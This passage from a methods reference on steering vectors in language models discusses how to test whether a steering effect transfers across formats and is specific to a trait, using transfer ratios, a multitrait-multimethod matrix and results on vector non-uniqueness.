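Questionnaires can include a similar safeguard by using reversed items, where agreement counts against the trait. Sixteen of the 44 items in the BFI-44 are reversed, so a general tendency to agree largely cancels out. DOSPERT has no reversed items, so a vector that only pushes a model toward high ratings would raise its risk score with nothing to offset the increase.

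The researcher can detect damage by scoring the target answer and its opposite separately instead of reporting only the margin between them. Pres and colleagues had GPT-4 write matching and opposing continuations for each prompt and measured how steering changed the likelihood of each. On the prompts where the unsteered model showed the weakest preference for immediate rewards, the steering vector lowered the rescaled log-likelihood of opposing continuations by 0.05 and that of matching ones by 0.02. The margin improved by 0.03 even though the model became less likely to write either kind. But likelihoods of prepared text don't show what the steered model would write on its own, so a test of free text still needs grades for coherence and relevance.

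### A transfer ratio

A single number can make results from different studies easier to compare. The transfer ratio is this reference's own summary measure, not an established statistic:

transfer ratio = effect of the transferred vector in the target format / best effect of a vector built in the target format

Both effects must be changes in the same score, preferably divided by the standard deviation of random directions' effects. A ratio of 1 means the transferred vector worked as well as a native one, and a ratio near 0 means almost nothing carried over.

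In the risk study, vectors built from descriptions of risk-takers shifted behaviour in the gambling games by a median of 0.7 control standard deviations. The most effective vectors, built from the models' own choices in those games, shifted it by 42.1, which gives a ratio of 0.7 / 42.1, or about 0.02. Kocielnik and colleagues use a similar measure, "retention", for own-choice vectors applied from one game to the other, and report 7 per cent. They don't define it for the description vectors because the descriptions mention no game, so there is no native game to use as a baseline.

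Noise keeps the ratio above zero even when nothing transfers. If random effects follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, half of them are larger than 0.67 in absolute value. If the study's medians ignore the sign, as its measure of retention does, a median of 0.7 is about what random vectors would produce. The ratio of 0.02 is therefore compatible with no transfer.

A small denominator makes the ratio larger. The own-choice vectors moved the questionnaires by a median of 1.8, which is also within the range of random directions. The Big Five descriptions moved them by 8.9, so the ratio from games to questionnaires is 0.20. That is ten times as high as in the other direction, although neither transfer was distinguishable from noise. The recovery ratios in the image experiments had the same weakness.

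Ceilings can distort either the numerator or the denominator of the ratio. In the games, for example, large doses of the own-choice vectors pushed many answers to their limits. A ceiling on the native vector's effect makes the denominator too small and the ratio too large, while a ceiling on the transferred vector's effect makes the ratio too small.

The hardest problem is that a native vector shares the target's format as well as its trait, so its effect may come partly from the format. When tested on the other game, the own-choice vectors kept 7 per cent of their effect, or about 2.9 control standard deviations. With that as the denominator, the descriptions' ratio would rise from 0.02 to 0.24. Both effects are too close to the noise for 0.24 to be a reliable estimate, but the change shows how much the ratio depends on the baseline. A published ratio should include both effects, their uncertainty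 and the range of effects from random directions.

### A matrix of traits and methods

The transfer ratio compares formats for one trait, so it can't show whether the vector is specific to that trait. Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod matrix (1959) tests both agreement across methods and specificity to the trait. A psychologist measures at least two traits in the same people, each by at least two methods, and tabulates the correlations between all the scores. For example, the traits might be caution and warmth, and the methods questionnaires and observed choices. The questionnaire score for caution should correlate well with caution in choices (convergent validity) and less with the questionnaire score for warmth (discriminant validity). If the questionnaire scores for caution and warmth correlate at 0.60 but the two measures of caution correlate at only 0.25, the scores depend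 more on the method than on the trait.

For steering, the researcher can replace the correlations with the changes that a vector causes. The numbers in this example are invented and represent standard deviations of the effects of random directions:

| Caution vector | Caution, ratings | Caution, choices | Warmth, ratings | Warmth, choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
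| C | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

Vector A raises ratings of both traits and hardly affects choices, which suggests that it raises ratings in general. Vector B changes caution in both formats and hardly changes warmth, as a caution vector should. A researcher who measured only ratings of caution would still prefer A. Vector C carries over between formats as well as B does, but it also makes the model warmer, so it may act on something broader, such as consideration for others. Testing only whether the effect carries over between formats would not distinguish B from C.

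Steering has an advantage over the original design, because the researcher causes the changes instead of inferring a common trait from differences between people. But the matrix still depends on well-chosen measures. If high numbers mean more of the trait on both the caution and warmth ratings, the researcher can use them to detect a preference for high numbers. But if high numbers mean less warmth, the same preference would raise the caution score and lower the warmth score, and the researcher might mistake this for a real trade-off between the traits. The methods must also differ enough, because two questionnaires with the same rating scale would make vector A appear to carry over.

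The risk study used two games and two questionnaires, but in the games it measured only risk-taking. Its results fill the caution columns of such a matrix, but not the column for an unrelated trait measured through choices.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, adapted the matrix to 56 benchmarks and 53 unsteered models. They compared how the benchmarks ranked the models and found that safety benchmarks for the same concept often agreed only weakly. In some cases, benchmarks that shared a design, such as the same task structure or scoring format, agreed more than benchmarks that shared a concept. The accuracy score on BBQ, a bias benchmark, ranked models more like reasoning benchmarks than like other bias benchmarks.

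Their analysis also shows that two benchmarks may agree only weakly because one is faulty, or because their designers meant different things by "bias" or "refusal". Desai and colleagues had to work with an incomplete design because existing benchmarks don't cover every concept with every method. A steering researcher can define the trait and write the missing tests before building the vector.

### Why different vectors can look identical

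More than one vector may pass all these tests. Venkatesh and Kurapath proved that, to a first approximation, infinitely many vectors have the same effect on a model's output, and then looked for such vectors in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. They steered five traits, including formality and truthfulness, and scored the text with automatic classifiers. Adding a random perpendicular vector to the original steering vector changed the trait scores by only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average.

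They also compared mean-difference vectors with vectors along the direction in which the activations varied most. The cosines between the two kinds ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the trait scores they produced never differed by more than about a quarter of a standard deviation. But the comparison includes no unsteered scores, so the scores could be similar because neither vector had much effect.

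The results for the raw logits suggest that many of these vectors were equivalent only on the trait score. When Venkatesh and Kurapath added a perpendicular vector of the same length as the original, the logits changed 54 to 105 per cent as much as they had under steering, but the trait classifiers could detect little of the effect.

The authors draw a different conclusion, because this change was smaller than the change from replacing the original vector with a random one. That result doesn't require the added vector to be inactive. Replacing v with a random vector r removes one effect and adds another, and if the two are roughly perpendicular in the logits, the total change is

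√(‖Jv‖² + ‖Jr‖²)

If the original, random and added vectors all move the logits equally far, adding a vector causes 1/√2 (about 0.71) times as much change as replacement does. The measured ratios in Qwen were 0.67 to 0.73.

A second test can separate vectors that look identical in the first. If the added vector changed the model's topic or made its text less coherent, a formality classifier might miss this, but a relevance judge or a different writing task could reveal it. But no practical number of tests would identify a single vector. To a first approximation, each margin on each question fixes one combination of the vector's components, so five hundred margins would leave at least 3,596 of 4,096 dimensions unconstrained.

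To claim that a steering effect transfers, it is enough to show that the chosen vector changes the trait in the formats tested and has little effect on other traits. Calling it the model's direction for caution is a stronger claim, because it implies the vector is unique, and many other directions could pass the same tests.
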